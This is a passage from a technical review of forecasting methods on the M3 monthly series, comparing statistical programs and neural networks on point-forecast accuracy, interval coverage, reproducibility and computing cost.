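| Bagged ETS | 13.71 | 0.83 |
| MAPA | 13.62 | 0.84 |

The average of the ETS and ARIMA forecasts beats both programs on sMAPE and MASE, even though ARIMA is clearly weaker than ETS on sMAPE. Apart from rounding, the average's MASE could not have been higher than 0.87, the mean of the two programs' MASE values. It was 0.84, so the two programs must often have missed in opposite directions. A forecaster who already has both programs can compute the average with one line of arithmetic.

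Progress since 2000 has been slow. MAPA has the lowest sMAPE in the table, but it is only 0.27 points below Theta's, a reduction of about 2%. MASE fell from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 3.5%, although rounding makes that percentage uncertain. For a series with values near 1,000, a 2% reduction lowers the typical error from roughly 139 to 136.

Even this is more than anyone can be sure of, because researchers have tried many methods on the same test values. But some real gain seems likely, since three different designs (SGT, bagged ETS and MAPA) improve on the best entrant's sMAPE, and the first two also improve on the best MASE by about 0.02. The order of the last four rows is much less certain. MAPA has the best sMAPE of the four but the worst MASE.

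Random draws inside SGT explain little of the difference. Smyl and colleagues found that its monthly sMAPE had a standard deviation of only 0.019 points between runs. Individual forecasts can be less stable, with an average deviation of 0.39% across seven runs and a maximum of almost 90%. Smyl and colleagues say such large deviations happen when the true value is small.

### Other automatic ARIMA programs

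The weak result for automatic ARIMA might reflect the way R's program searches for a model. *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series*, by Njimi and Mélard, allows a rough check by comparing two older programs on M3.

TRAMO, a program from the Bank of Spain, prepares series for seasonal adjustment. It decides whether to take logarithms, looks for outliers and chooses an ARIMA model. The outliers can be an unusual value in a single month, a disturbance that fades away or a permanent shift in level. TSE-AX, an expert system, imitates the steps a human analyst would take and fits at most 32 models before choosing one. An earlier version of it competed in M3.

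The next table shows their monthly results at the 18-month horizon. The last row weights the subjects by their number of series.

| Subject | Series | TRAMO, sMAPE | TSE-AX, sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 474 | 26.48 | 26.50 |
| Industry | 334 | 12.69 | 12.97 |
| Macro | 312 | 6.69 | 6.83 |
| Finance | 145 | 12.89 | 12.25 |
| Demographic | 111 | 8.44 | 7.78 |
| Other | 52 | 10.23 | 9.70 |
| All monthly | 1,428 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

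The figures appear to be cumulative averages over months 1 to 18, because errors for month 18 alone would be several points higher. If so, both programs are slightly less accurate than R's automatic ARIMA and much less accurate than Theta. Their search strategies differ considerably, but their accuracy is almost the same. Njimi and Mélard tested 60 combinations of subject and horizon on the monthly data and found a significant difference in three, the number expected by chance.

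The subject of a series affects the error far more than the choice of program does. Errors on the 474 series from individual firms are about four times as large as those on national aggregates, and these series account for more than half of the total sMAPE. A program that does slightly better on them can do worse on almost all the others and still score well overall.

X-13, the seasonal adjustment program that statistical agencies use, also chooses ARIMA models automatically. In freerangestats.info's *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (2015), X-13 failed to fit a model to 412 of the 3,003 M3 series without human help, while R's automatic ARIMA fitted all of them. X-13 chose the wrong amount of differencing for some series and could not estimate the effect of the number of trading days in a month for some short seasonal ones. A few failures had nothing to do with forecasting,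 such as those caused by invented dates before the year 1000.

On the series it could handle, X-13 was slightly worse than R's program on MASE and slightly better on percentage errors. Averaging the two programs' forecasts gave better results than either program alone on every measure. That comparison is crude because the test used the R program's forecasts wherever X-13 produced none. X-13's failures matter more in an unattended system. An agency statistician can fix the settings when a series produces an error message, but a warehouse system with 100,000 products would have thousands of missing forecasts every month.

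### Whether complex methods beat simple ones

The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page lists as the competition's first finding that statistically sophisticated or complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. According to the university, M3 led its organisers to similar conclusions. *Explaining the Results of the M3 Forecasting Competition* (2001), a commentary on M3, also favours simpler methods, along with pooling (averaging several forecasts).

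Hyndman replies that the methods that did best in M3 were far from simple. ForecastPro supports this, since it chose among several families of models with rules that took years to develop. *A broad family of fast and effective forecast methods* (freerangestats.info, 2016) recounts that Theta became known as a complex new algorithm before Hyndman and Billah reduced it to exponential smoothing with drift. Their work showed that Theta was simple to compute despite its complicated description, which removed one of the two best examples for Hyndman's argument.

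Fiorucci and colleagues provide the best test on the monthly series because they ran methods of increasing complexity on the same data with the same software. The first four methods in the table and the optimised Theta use the same seasonal adjustment.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | 14.17 | 0.93 |
| Exponential smoothing with a damped trend | 13.96 | 0.88 |
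| Theta | 13.83 | 0.86 |
| Smoothing with a freely estimated drift | 15.06 | 0.86 |
| Dynamic optimised Theta | 13.74 | 0.85 |
| ETS | 14.07 | 0.86 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 15.30 | 0.88 |

The organisers' conclusion holds up well on sMAPE. Damped-trend smoothing, a 1985 method, beats both ETS and automatic ARIMA, and even simple exponential smoothing comes within 0.1 points of ETS. The MASE results favour simple methods less, with ETS slightly better than the damped trend and much better than simple exponential smoothing.

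Much of the simple methods' accuracy comes from seasonal adjustment. Without it, the sMAPE of simple exponential smoothing rises from 14.17% to 16.14%. That increase is about seven times the total improvement over Theta since 2000.

The drift is a clear example of complexity making forecasts worse. Theta fixes the drift at half the historical slope, and when the program estimates it freely, sMAPE rises by more than a point while MASE stays the same. Fiorucci and colleagues attribute this kind of discrepancy to a small number of very large errors. The estimated drift is harmless on most series but makes the forecast badly wrong on a few.

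This also explains how a program free to choose any ARIMA model can forecast worse than simple exponential smoothing, which is a special case of ARIMA. The program has to choose the model and estimate its parameters from a few years of noisy data, and each additional choice can introduce error. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos recall in *Statistical and machine learning forecasting methods* that theoretical statisticians objected furiously to the early results on such grounds as that the more general program should forecast at least as well. That argument would be sound if the program knew the right model and its parameters.

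More complexity can still help if it controls those mistakes. The dynamic optimised Theta model in the table estimates how much of the slope to keep and updates the line as each value arrives. It is slightly more accurate than standard Theta on both scores. Optimising the model lowered MASE by 3.6% on the 698 monthly series that ETS classified as trended, but raised it by 0.8% on the other 730. SGT, MAPA and bagged ETS are also more elaborate than Theta and slightly more accurate.

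The organisers' claim that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simpler ones is right, because it requires only that some complex methods fail to do so, and automatic ARIMA does fail. The claim does not mean that the simplest method is usually best. On the monthly series, the better methods generally adjust for seasonality, project trends cautiously and use some form of averaging, and a fairly simple program can do all three.

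### Different figures for the same program

Readers who look up Theta's sMAPE on the M3 monthly series will find several answers.

| Version of Theta | Monthly sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Published tables, as Yapar and colleagues reprint them | 13.83 |
| Published figure, as Fiorucci and colleagues quote it | 13.85 |
| Stored M3 forecasts, rescored by Smyl and colleagues | 13.89 |
| R's forecast package, run by Smyl and colleagues | 13.86 |
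| Fiorucci and colleagues, original steps | 13.83 |
| Fiorucci and colleagues, smoothing with drift fixed at half the slope | 13.87 |
| Fiorucci and colleagues, as a statistical model | 13.85 |

The methods in the last three rows are mathematically equivalent, so their scores should be identical. The scores differ because each version searches numerically for the best smoothing weight and starting level from a different starting point, and sometimes stops at a different answer. Differences of a few hundredths of a point between papers are therefore not evidence that one method is more accurate than another.

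Other programs' scores vary more between runs. Automatic ARIMA has a monthly sMAPE of 15.30% in Fiorucci and colleagues' run and 14.98% in Smyl and colleagues' later one, a difference larger than MAPA's lead over Theta.

The most striking case is on the yearly series, where the paper that introduced MAPA reported an sMAPE of 18.7% for automatic ETS, while Smyl and colleagues got 17.00% with nominally the same program. Smyl and colleagues suggest that the default settings of ETS had changed in the meantime. Fiorucci and colleagues' figure of 16.89%, from version 6.1 of the forecast package, fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A new method that scored 17.5% would have beaten the MAPA paper's figure for ETS but not Smyl and colleagues' figure.

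Smyl and colleagues reran MAPA and got consistently better results than its original paper reported. Using the published numbers would have made SGT look better by comparison. The paper's MASE figures would also have been misleading, because they always used the one-step scale.

*Reproducibility in Forecasting Research* (Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues, 2015) reports a case in which nobody could recover the original numbers. Two teams independently tried to reproduce a prize-winning 2003 paper by Miller and Williams on shrinking seasonal indices towards 1, which used 55 monthly series from the first M competition. The teams had to guess how Miller and Williams had started the smoothing, whether they had used a rolling origin and which errors they had used to choose a smoothing method. Letters to Miller and Williams settled some of these questions.

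After several rounds, the two teams' results nearly agreed. One team worked in MATLAB and the other in Excel, whose optimiser had stopped at a poor solution on one series. When both used the same smoothing parameters, their results matched exactly, but neither team could reproduce the original figures.

The failure only partly affected the paper's conclusions. One of its two shrinkage methods still beat ordinary seasonal indices over all 55 series, by 0.4% to 5.2%, compared with the 1.6% to 6.7% reported in the paper. The other method made forecasts worse at longer horizons, contrary to the paper.

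Even Naive2 was hard to reproduce. In *Reproduction of Forecasting Methods in the M Competitions*, Boylan, Babai and colleagues (2016) report that a researcher named Simmons tried and failed to recalculate its seasonal indices in 1986. Makridakis then explained by letter that the program shifted the data before computing the moving average, to avoid losing the second half of the last seasonal cycle, which the competition paper had not mentioned. Boylan and colleagues had to work out further details themselves before their indices matched the originals, including what the program did with series too short for its usual way of averaging the ratios.

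Shared code removes most of this guesswork, but only if the software stays the same. Fiorucci and colleagues list the versions they used, R 3.2.1 with forecast 6.1 and Mcomp 0.10-34, so a later researcher can install the same versions and find out whether a different score comes from the method or from a software update.

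## Interval forecasts on the M3 monthly series

The M3 entrants submitted only point forecasts, so nobody can score intervals from ForecastPro, ForecastX or the other programs as they stood in 2000. All the evidence on intervals comes from programs that researchers ran on the same series years later.

Smyl and colleagues scored five programs on the monthly series with MSIS, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval and divides the sum by the scale. They also report how often the actual value fell below each bound, and the difference between the two percentages is the coverage. For SGT, 92.55% of the values were below the upper bound of the 90% interval and 5.21% were below the lower bound, so about 87.3% were inside.

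| Program | MSIS, 90% level | MSIS, 98% level | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 98% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGT | 5.10 | 8.20 | 87.3% | 95.8% |
| ETS | 5.17 | 8.42 | 87.1% | 95.4% |
| MAPA | 5.50 | 10.23 | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 5.54 | 9.94 | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Theta | 5.62 | 10.25 | 84.7% | 93.6% |

The intervals from all five programs contain too few of the actual values at both levels, and chance is unlikely to explain this. The smallest shortfall at the 90% level is 2.7 points. If true coverage were 90%, the standard error of the observed rate would be about 0.8 points, even if the 18 forecasts for a series always hit or missed together, leaving in effect only 1,428 observations.

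SGT has the best score at both levels, but leads ETS by only about 1% at the 90% level and 3% at the 98% level. The other three programs trail these two by much more, especially at the 98% level, where the penalty for each unit by which a value falls outside the interval is 100 instead of 20.

The ratio of the two scores also shows how severe the misses are. If errors were normally distributed and the intervals were correct, the 98% score would be 1.29 times the 90% score. It is about 1.6 times for SGT and ETS and about 1.8 or 1.9 times for the other three, so values far outside the expected range are more common than they would be under a correct normal distribution.

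### Misses above and below

A correct 98% interval leaves 1% of the values above it and 1% below it. Every program misses more often on the high side.

| Program | Above the 98% interval | Below the 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SGT | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| ETS | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| MAPA | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Theta | 4.2% | 2.3% |

Actual values fall below the ETS lower bound almost exactly as often as they should, but they exceed the upper bound more than three times as often as they should. If a shop's sales behaved like these series and it stocked up to the upper bound, it would expect to run short in one month out of 100 but would actually run short in about one out of 29.

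Smyl and colleagues do not explain the imbalance. One possible cause is that positive quantities often have a longer tail upwards than downwards, which a symmetric interval ignores. Another is that some methods project trends cautiously. Theta, for example, carries forward only half of the historical slope, so its whole interval sits too low if a series keeps growing at its old rate. Widening the intervals equally on both sides would correct the upper bound of ETS but make its lower bound too low.

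### Monthly series compared with the rest of M3

The monthly intervals are still better than the yearly and quarterly ones. The next table gives the coverage of 90% intervals, again calculated from Smyl and colleagues' figures. For the yearly series, the first row shows LGT, the non-seasonal version of SGT.

| Program | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGT or LGT | 85.2% | 78.4% | 87.3% |
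| ETS | 79.2% | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| MAPA | 71.6% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 73.1% | 75.7% | 86.4% |
| Theta | 78.1% | 81.5% | 84.7% |

Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, found the same pattern for ETS and also concluded that its M3 intervals achieved their nominal coverage only for monthly series. Given the 87.1% in the table, this seems to overstate the monthly coverage slightly.

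In freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016), nominal 80% and 95% intervals across all of M3 covered 75% and 90% of the values for ETS, and 74% and 88% for automatic ARIMA. These averages pool the individual forecasts, so the monthly series dominate them.

In the same test, coverage was better on series with longer test periods. The reported explanation is that the intervals widen at longer horizons, so ordinary randomness matters more than having chosen the wrong model. But in M3 the longest test periods all belong to monthly series, so the better coverage could equally come from their longer histories. Deciding between the two explanations would require measuring coverage at each horizon within the monthly set.

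### Why the intervals are too narrow

Exponential smoothing began as a method for point forecasts. In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000) matched each version to a statistical model that gives the same point forecasts, which lets a program compute intervals too. The usual calculation estimates the standard deviation of the one-step errors in the history, increases it with the horizon by a formula that depends on the model, and assumes that the errors are normal. A 90% interval extends 1.645 times the increased standard deviation on each side of the point forecast.

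This calculation accounts for future random shocks but treats nearly everything else as known. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) attributes the overly narrow intervals of almost all time series models to such omissions. It cites a 2002 study in which nominal 95% intervals from ETS models covered between 71% and 87% of held-back values.

The program has to estimate the model's parameters, and errors in them grow with the horizon. Suppose a series is a random walk with a constant drift, and the program estimates the drift from $k$ monthly changes. If each month's shock has variance $\sigma^2$, the forecast error at horizon $h$ has variance

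$$\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{k}\right).$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. With the shortest M3 monthly history, $k$ is 47. The second term then hardly matters one month ahead, but it makes the standard deviation 18% larger eighteen months ahead, so a nominal 90% interval that ignores it covers only about 84% of the values. With the longest history, 126 months, the same interval would cover about 88%.

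The choice of model adds more uncertainty. ETS and automatic ARIMA choose one model from many and then compute the interval as if that model were certain to be right. The model can also stop being right after the training data end, when a firm loses a customer or a statistical agency changes a definition. In the freerangestats.info test, a small group of series had no actual values inside their intervals.

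The assumption of normal errors matters most for the outer bounds. Smyl and colleagues' reduced versions of SGT show what each part contributes to the monthly intervals.

| Version of SGT | MSIS, 90% level | MSIS, 98% level |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.10 | 8.20 |
| Normally distributed errors | 5.15 | 8.55 |
| Error size independent of level | 5.29 | 8.89 |
| No global trend | 5.88 | 9.70 |

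Assuming normal errors raises the score by 1% at the 90% level and 4% at the 98% level. Keeping the error size constant raises it by about twice as much at 98%, because the intervals for a series that has grown are then based partly on its smaller, earlier errors. Without either feature, SGT would lose its lead over ETS at that level. Leaving out the trend worsens the score most, as it does for the point forecasts.

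SGT also allows for uncertainty in its parameters, yet its 90% intervals cover only 0.2 percentage points more than those of ETS. Parameter uncertainty and non-normal errors therefore probably explain only part of the shortfall in coverage on the monthly series, unless SGT handles them poorly.

### Using past errors instead of a normal curve

Both ETS and automatic ARIMA can drop the normal assumption by simulating future paths with shocks drawn from the model's past errors. In the freerangestats.info test, this lowered the coverage of 95% intervals from 90% to 88% for ETS and from 88% to 86% for ARIMA. Smyl and colleagues also found the simulated intervals narrower and worse. This is probably because the models are fitted to the history, so their errors there tend to be smaller than on new data. The simulated shocks keep the shape of those past errors, but they also tend to be too small.

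Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, take the shape of the forecast distribution from the quantiles of a model's past errors and its spread from the model's forecast standard deviation at each horizon. They scale the quantiles around the median by the ratio of that standard deviation to the standard deviation of the past errors. The forecast standard deviation includes a correction for the number of estimated parameters.

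They tested this and three related methods on 14,407 monthly M4 series, using Theta, ETS and ARIMA to forecast up to 12 months ahead. Averaged over the horizons, every variant beat the normal distribution, by up to 4.6%. Errors from within the history, which the program already has, worked better than errors from one-step forecasts of held-back values in 11 of 12 combinations.

The gain may not carry over to 98% intervals on M3. The continuous ranked probability score used in this study averages the quantile loss over all levels, so it is a weak measure of the outermost bounds. A history of 48 months also contains fewer than 50 one-step errors, so an estimate of their 99th percentile depends on the one or two largest.

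### Better coverage with a worse score

In Long and colleagues' results on the monthly series, coverage and MSIS favour different methods. The 90% intervals from their faster sampler for SGT, in the version whose error size depends on the level of the series, contain almost exactly 90% of the observed values.

| Monthly series | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 98% intervals | MSIS, 90% level | MSIS, 98% level |
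|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGT, original sampler | 87.3% | 95.8% | 5.10 | 8.20 |
| SGT, faster sampler | 90.0% | 97.1% | 5.22 | 8.52 |

Long and colleagues say that the faster sampler's intervals tend to be wider because it covers a larger range of tail shapes, including more extreme ones. On the monthly series, the extra width evidently added more to the score than it removed in penalties.

Average coverage can be right even when the individual intervals have the wrong widths. Suppose a series has a scale of 1, and its forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in the first nine months and 3 in the last nine. Forecaster A knows that the uncertainty triples but makes every 90% interval a tenth too narrow. Forecaster B uses a single width for all 18 months, chosen to give 90% coverage overall.

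| | Half-width, months 1–9 | Half-width, months 10–18 | Coverage | Expected MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1.48 | 4.44 | 86% | 8.4 |
| Forecaster B | 3.85 | 3.85 | 90% | 10.5 |

B's intervals cover nearly all observations in the first half and only 80% in the second. These errors cancel in the overall coverage, but the unnecessary width early on and the large misses later still worsen B's score.

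Coverage that is too high for some series can also cancel out coverage that is too low for others. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered an average of 80% to 83% of the values across nine processes at every history length, but coverage in individual conditions ranged from 58% to 92%.

A similar effect may explain the monthly result, but the published averages are not enough to confirm it. Heavier tails widen the intervals on calm series as well as on those where the model is wrong. The faster sampler could therefore reach 90% coverage with intervals that are too wide on many series and still too narrow on others.

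Coverage and MSIS often improve together. On the quarterly series, the faster sampler raises the coverage of SGT's 90% intervals from 78.4% to 84.4% and lowers the MSIS from 7.64 to 7.19. But even with the original sampler, SGT has a lower MSIS than ETS (7.64 against 7.99), although its coverage is three percentage points lower.

For monthly data, the original sampler is the better choice for a planner who weighs interval width against misses the way MSIS does. A planner who has promised a particular service level may prefer the faster sampler, because actual values exceed its 99th percentile 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the original.

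### Good point forecasts with poor intervals

MAPA has the lowest sMAPE of the five programs on the monthly series but the worst coverage at both levels. Automatic ARIMA, which has the highest sMAPE, has a better MSIS than MAPA at the 98% level.

Comparing MSIS with MASE is fairer, because both divide by the same scale. MAPA is second only to SGT on MASE, yet its MSIS at the 98% level is almost as high as Theta's, the worst of the five. ETS and Theta both have a MASE of 0.86, but Theta's MSIS at that level is 22% higher. The difference must come mostly from how the two programs set their bounds. On this evidence, a company that already uses Theta or MAPA for point forecasts has no strong reason to switch, but it should not rely on their standard 98% intervals. It could check the bounds against its own past forecasts and widen them where necessary.

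### Intervals from similar series

*Déjà vu*, by Kang and colleagues, presents a method called Similarity that forecasts a series without fitting a model to it. Similarity removes any seasonal pattern from a monthly series, smooths the result and divides it by its last value. It then searches the 48,000 monthly M4 series for the 500 whose recent histories are most like that of the target series. To produce the point forecast, it takes the median of what happened next in those 500 series and restores the target's level and seasonal pattern.

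The bounds are quantiles of the same 500 futures, but these futures vary too little because they come from series chosen for being alike. The method therefore hides the last 18 months of the history, forecasts them and finds the percentage adjustment to the bounds that gives the best MSIS. With an adjustment of 5%, for example, bounds of 900 and 1,100 become 855 and 1,155. Series that are harder to forecast tended to need larger adjustments.

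These results are for 95% intervals on 2,045 monthly series. Because 617 of those series come from the first M competition, the results are not comparable with the MSIS figures above. SHD is the average of three exponential smoothing methods. The penalty is the MSIS minus the width.

| Method | MSIS | Coverage | Values below the upper bound | Width | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.33 | 90.7% | 94.2% | 4.30 | 3.03 |
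| Automatic ARIMA | 8.35 | 89.3% | 94.7% | 4.09 | 4.26 |
| Theta | 7.98 | 88.8% | 93.4% | 4.07 | 3.91 |
| SHD | 7.90 | 89.3% | 93.5% | 4.28 | 3.62 |
| Similarity | 7.64 | 90.5% | 95.9% | 4.85 | 2.79 |
| Average of ETS and Similarity | 6.59 | 93.1% | 96.4% | 4.58 | 2.01 |

ARIMA's intervals are 5% narrower than ETS's, but its penalty for values outside them is 40% higher. Kang and colleagues say that Similarity estimates uncertainty better than the statistical methods. On the monthly series, this is true of the upper bound, which should exceed 97.5% of the values. But ETS has slightly better overall coverage than Similarity and a lower MSIS.

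Averaging the two methods' bounds works much better than using either method alone. As with point forecasts, the averaged interval never scores worse than the mean of the two scores, and it can score much better when the two intervals err in different directions. Suppose the actual value is 124 and the intervals are 100 to 120 and 110 to 130. At the 95% level, the first interval misses the value by 4 and scores 180, while the second contains it and scores 20. The averaged interval, 105 to 125, also contains the value and scores 20.

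The freerangestats.info test combined the ETS and ARIMA intervals more cautiously, taking the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds. Over all of M3, its 80% intervals covered 83% of the values and its 95% intervals covered 94%. Ellis recommends this rule for 95% intervals but considers it too conservative for monthly data at 80%. The rule also becomes riskier with more models, because a single bad one can make the combined interval too wide to be useful. Averaging the bounds reduces this effect, but nobody has published monthly M3 scores that compare the two rules directly.

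## Machine learning and pre-trained models on the M3 monthly series

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models have built-in assumptions about how trends and seasonal patterns behave. Machine-learning methods have far fewer and must learn such patterns from the data, which is hard when a monthly history has only 48 to 126 values. Much of their progress on M3 has come from training them on more data.

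The original competition included one automated neural network. Its sMAPE over all M3 series was 14.1%, about the same as the Box–Jenkins entry's and a full percentage point above Theta's. In 2011 Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos published the results of a neural network contest on a subset of the monthly series. Makridakis and colleagues report that none of the 22 neural and related methods beat Theta. The best network came close to Theta on sMAPE (15.18% against 14.89%) but not on MASE (1.25 against 1.13).

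### Networks trained on one series at a time

In 2018 Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 of the 1,428 monthly series. Ahmed and colleagues had selected the same series in 2010, choosing those with 81 to 126 months of data, but had compared machine-learning methods only with each other. Makridakis and his colleagues began their study after trying to replicate an article that reported very accurate forecasts of share prices. They wrote to two of the article's authors for the necessary details, but neither sent them.

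Each network was trained on a single series. The multilayer perceptron, the most familiar type, used up to five recent values and one hidden layer to forecast the next month. With five inputs, it had 11 hidden nodes and 78 adjustable weights, but an 81-month history provides only 76 examples for estimating them.

The network's five months of inputs also didn't include the same month a year earlier, so it could not learn the seasonal pattern directly. Removing that pattern beforehand lowered its one-month-ahead sMAPE from 9.15% to 8.16%. The next table shows results after the researchers transformed and adjusted the data. In the one-month column, every forecast is for one month ahead, and the program receives each actual value before forecasting the next.

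| Method | sMAPE, one month ahead | sMAPE, months 1–18 | MASE, months 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 7.23 | 10.89 | 0.90 |
| ETS | 7.12 | 11.26 | 0.92 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 7.19 | 11.28 | 0.89 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.25 | 11.26 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17 | 12.09 | 0.93 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.39 | 12.29 | 0.96 |
| Naive2 | 8.58 | 12.77 | 1.05 |

In forecasts one month ahead, eight of the ten machine-learning methods had a higher sMAPE than Naive2. The LSTM, a network designed to retain information over long stretches of data, had the highest at 11.67%. Only the two best networks were included in the 18-month test.

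Makridakis and colleagues concluded that the statistical methods were more accurate on both scores and at all horizons. This conclusion is right for sMAPE but slightly too strong for MASE, on which the Bayesian network beat simple exponential smoothing. The network also tied with Theta over the first six months, with a MASE of 0.64.

The researchers gave the networks some help by choosing the data preparation that produced the perceptron's best forecasts of the test values, which no forecaster could do in practice. Even with that preparation, the perceptron's sMAPE was 7.96%, worse than that of every statistical method except Naive2.

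Overfitting was part of the problem. A radial basis function network fitted the histories more closely than ETS did (a normalised squared error of 1.66% against 2.30%) but forecast much worse (9.57% against 7.12%). Training directly for longer horizons also failed. A perceptron that fed its own forecasts back in as inputs had an 18-month sMAPE of 12.29%, while one with 18 outputs, one for each month, had 13.49%. With five inputs and 18 outputs, an 81-month history yields only 59 training examples.

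Critics, including several commentators on the M4 competition, objected that such studies had not made full use of recent advances in deep learning, which uses larger networks with many layers. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) summarise these objections in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* and reply that no mature deep-learning package for forecasting was publicly available when they did the earlier work in 2017. The 2018 results are therefore good evidence against fitting a small network to each short series, but little evidence about networks that learn from many series at once.

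### Networks trained on many series together

The 2022 study tested global methods by training each of four networks from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting toolkit, on all the series of the same frequency together. The 1,045 longer monthly histories contain at least 84,000 values in total, so a network can learn from them how monthly series tend to behave and apply this to each one.

Of the four networks, DeepAR keeps a summary of earlier months that it updates each month, and the feed-forward network is a larger version of the perceptron. The transformer, first developed for language, learns which past months to weight most. WaveNet, originally built to generate audio, combines values spaced increasingly far apart.

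The researchers chose the settings by hiding the last 18 months of each history, so they did not need the test values. They then trained 50 copies of each network from different random starting weights and took the median forecast for each month. They also made a combined forecast from the median of all 200 copies. For comparison, they averaged the forecasts of ETS and automatic ARIMA.

| Method, 1,045 series | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time |
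|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 11.17 | 0.90 | 34 minutes |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.98 | 0.91 | 44 minutes |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 10.97 | 0.88 | 78 minutes |
| DeepAR | 11.25 | 0.93 | 6.3 days |
| Transformer | 11.36 | 0.96 | 23 hours |
| Feed-forward network | 11.51 | 0.91 | 23 hours |
| WaveNet | 11.51 | 0.97 | 6.2 days |
| All four networks combined | 10.41 | 0.86 | 14.4 days |

No single type of network beat ETS on sMAPE or MASE, even with 50 copies. Combining all four types reduced sMAPE by 5% and MASE by about 2% compared with the average of ETS and ARIMA.

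The size of this lead depends on which statistical results one uses. Automatic ARIMA had an sMAPE of 11.28% on these series in 2018 but 11.98% in 2022, a difference larger than the networks' lead of 0.56 points. Theta is missing from the 2022 comparison on this subset, but its 2018 score of 10.89% suggests that the combined networks led it by about half a point.

The study also covered all 1,428 monthly series. It reports errors by horizon only for M3 as a whole, but its figures for months 13 to 18 come from the monthly series alone. The monthly series' errors for months 1 to 12 follow by subtraction.

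| sMAPE, 1,428 series | Months 1–12 | Months 13–18 | All 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.5 | 16.7 | 13.89 |
| ETS | 12.6 | 17.2 | 14.14 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 12.3 | 16.8 | 13.83 |
| DeepAR | 12.5 | 16.0 | 13.64 |
| WaveNet | 12.6 | 16.4 | 13.84 |
| Feed-forward network | 13.1 | 16.8 | 14.36 |
| All four networks combined | 11.9 | 15.4 | 13.07 |

The combined networks' sMAPE is 5.9% below Theta's, about three times MAPA's improvement. Most of the gain is at long horizons, where the error is 8% below Theta's in months 13 to 18, compared with about 5% in the first year. On a series with values near 1,000, the typical error over all 18 months falls from about 139 to 131.

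N-BEATS, another global network, reached 13.11% with its own large ensemble, so this gain does not depend on GluonTS. But Makridakis and colleagues also list EXP, a statistical method from 2019, at 13.43%, and the combined GluonTS networks reduce that error by only 2.7%.

DeepAR is slightly worse than ETS on the 1,045 longer series but half a point better on the full set, so its advantage must come from the 383 series with short histories. The averages imply an sMAPE of about 22% for ETS on those series and about 20% for DeepAR. DeepAR's figure is approximate because the researchers may have retrained the network on the larger set. Still, learning from other series should help most with short histories, which contain the least information themselves. The 2018 study left out these series, which are also by far the hardest to forecast.

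Training on many series doesn't help every kind of model. A linear regression that forecast each month from the previous 18, with the same coefficients for all monthly series, had an sMAPE of 17.57%, worse than Naive2's 16.89%. One set of linear coefficients apparently can't fit so many seasonal patterns and trends.

The combined networks had lower errors than the average of ETS and ARIMA, by 7.3% on the yearly series, 7.5% on the quarterly, 5.5% on the monthly and 1.1% on the "other" series. In a test of average ranks over all of M3, they were significantly better than the eight other methods in the test, which did not include Theta, EXP or N-BEATS.

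The researchers also repeated the comparison with the series cut one forecast period earlier. Averaged over both cuts, the combined networks' monthly sMAPE was 13.32%, against 14.28% for the average of ETS and ARIMA. This makes it less likely that the original result came from a lucky starting date. But the earlier test period is the same 18 months that the researchers had held out to choose the networks' settings. If they kept those settings, the networks had an advantage in the second test.

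### Why the networks do better at longer horizons

On the 1,045 longer series, the combined networks were less accurate than the average of ETS and ARIMA for the first three months and more accurate from the fourth onwards.

| sMAPE, 1,045 series | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 7.91 | 9.28 | 9.45 | 10.73 | 15.07 |
| All four networks combined | 8.55 | 9.41 | 8.87 | 10.06 | 13.81 |

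Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to what each method is fitted to minimise. They describe the networks as optimised for the whole forecast period, whereas statistical programs usually choose their parameters to reduce the error one month ahead.

Researchers tested how the training target affects Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing with a straight-line trend. One version minimised the one-month-ahead error in the historical data, and the other minimised the average error over 18 months. The first was more accurate at short horizons and the second at long ones. Part of the neural networks' advantage may therefore come from their training target, which a statistical program could easily copy.

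This explanation fits the feed-forward network and DeepAR better than it fits WaveNet. The feed-forward network forecasts all 18 months at once and, as expected, has a high error in the first month (10.35%) and the lowest error of the four networks in the eighteenth (14.08%). DeepAR forecasts one month at a time and has a low first-month error (8.05%). WaveNet also forecasts one month at a time, but its first-month error is 10.06%, so something else must affect its accuracy.

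Based on these results, a shop that reorders stock every month has no reason to replace ETS and ARIMA with the networks. The networks' error is 8% lower for plans that look 18 months ahead, but they may still require too much computing to be practical.

### The cost of training

The combined forecast took about 20 minutes of computing per series, compared with 4.5 seconds for the average of ETS and ARIMA. These times exclude the search for good settings, which took another 7,289 hours, or about ten months on one machine. Combining about 75 networks was nearly as accurate as combining 200 and took about a third of the time.

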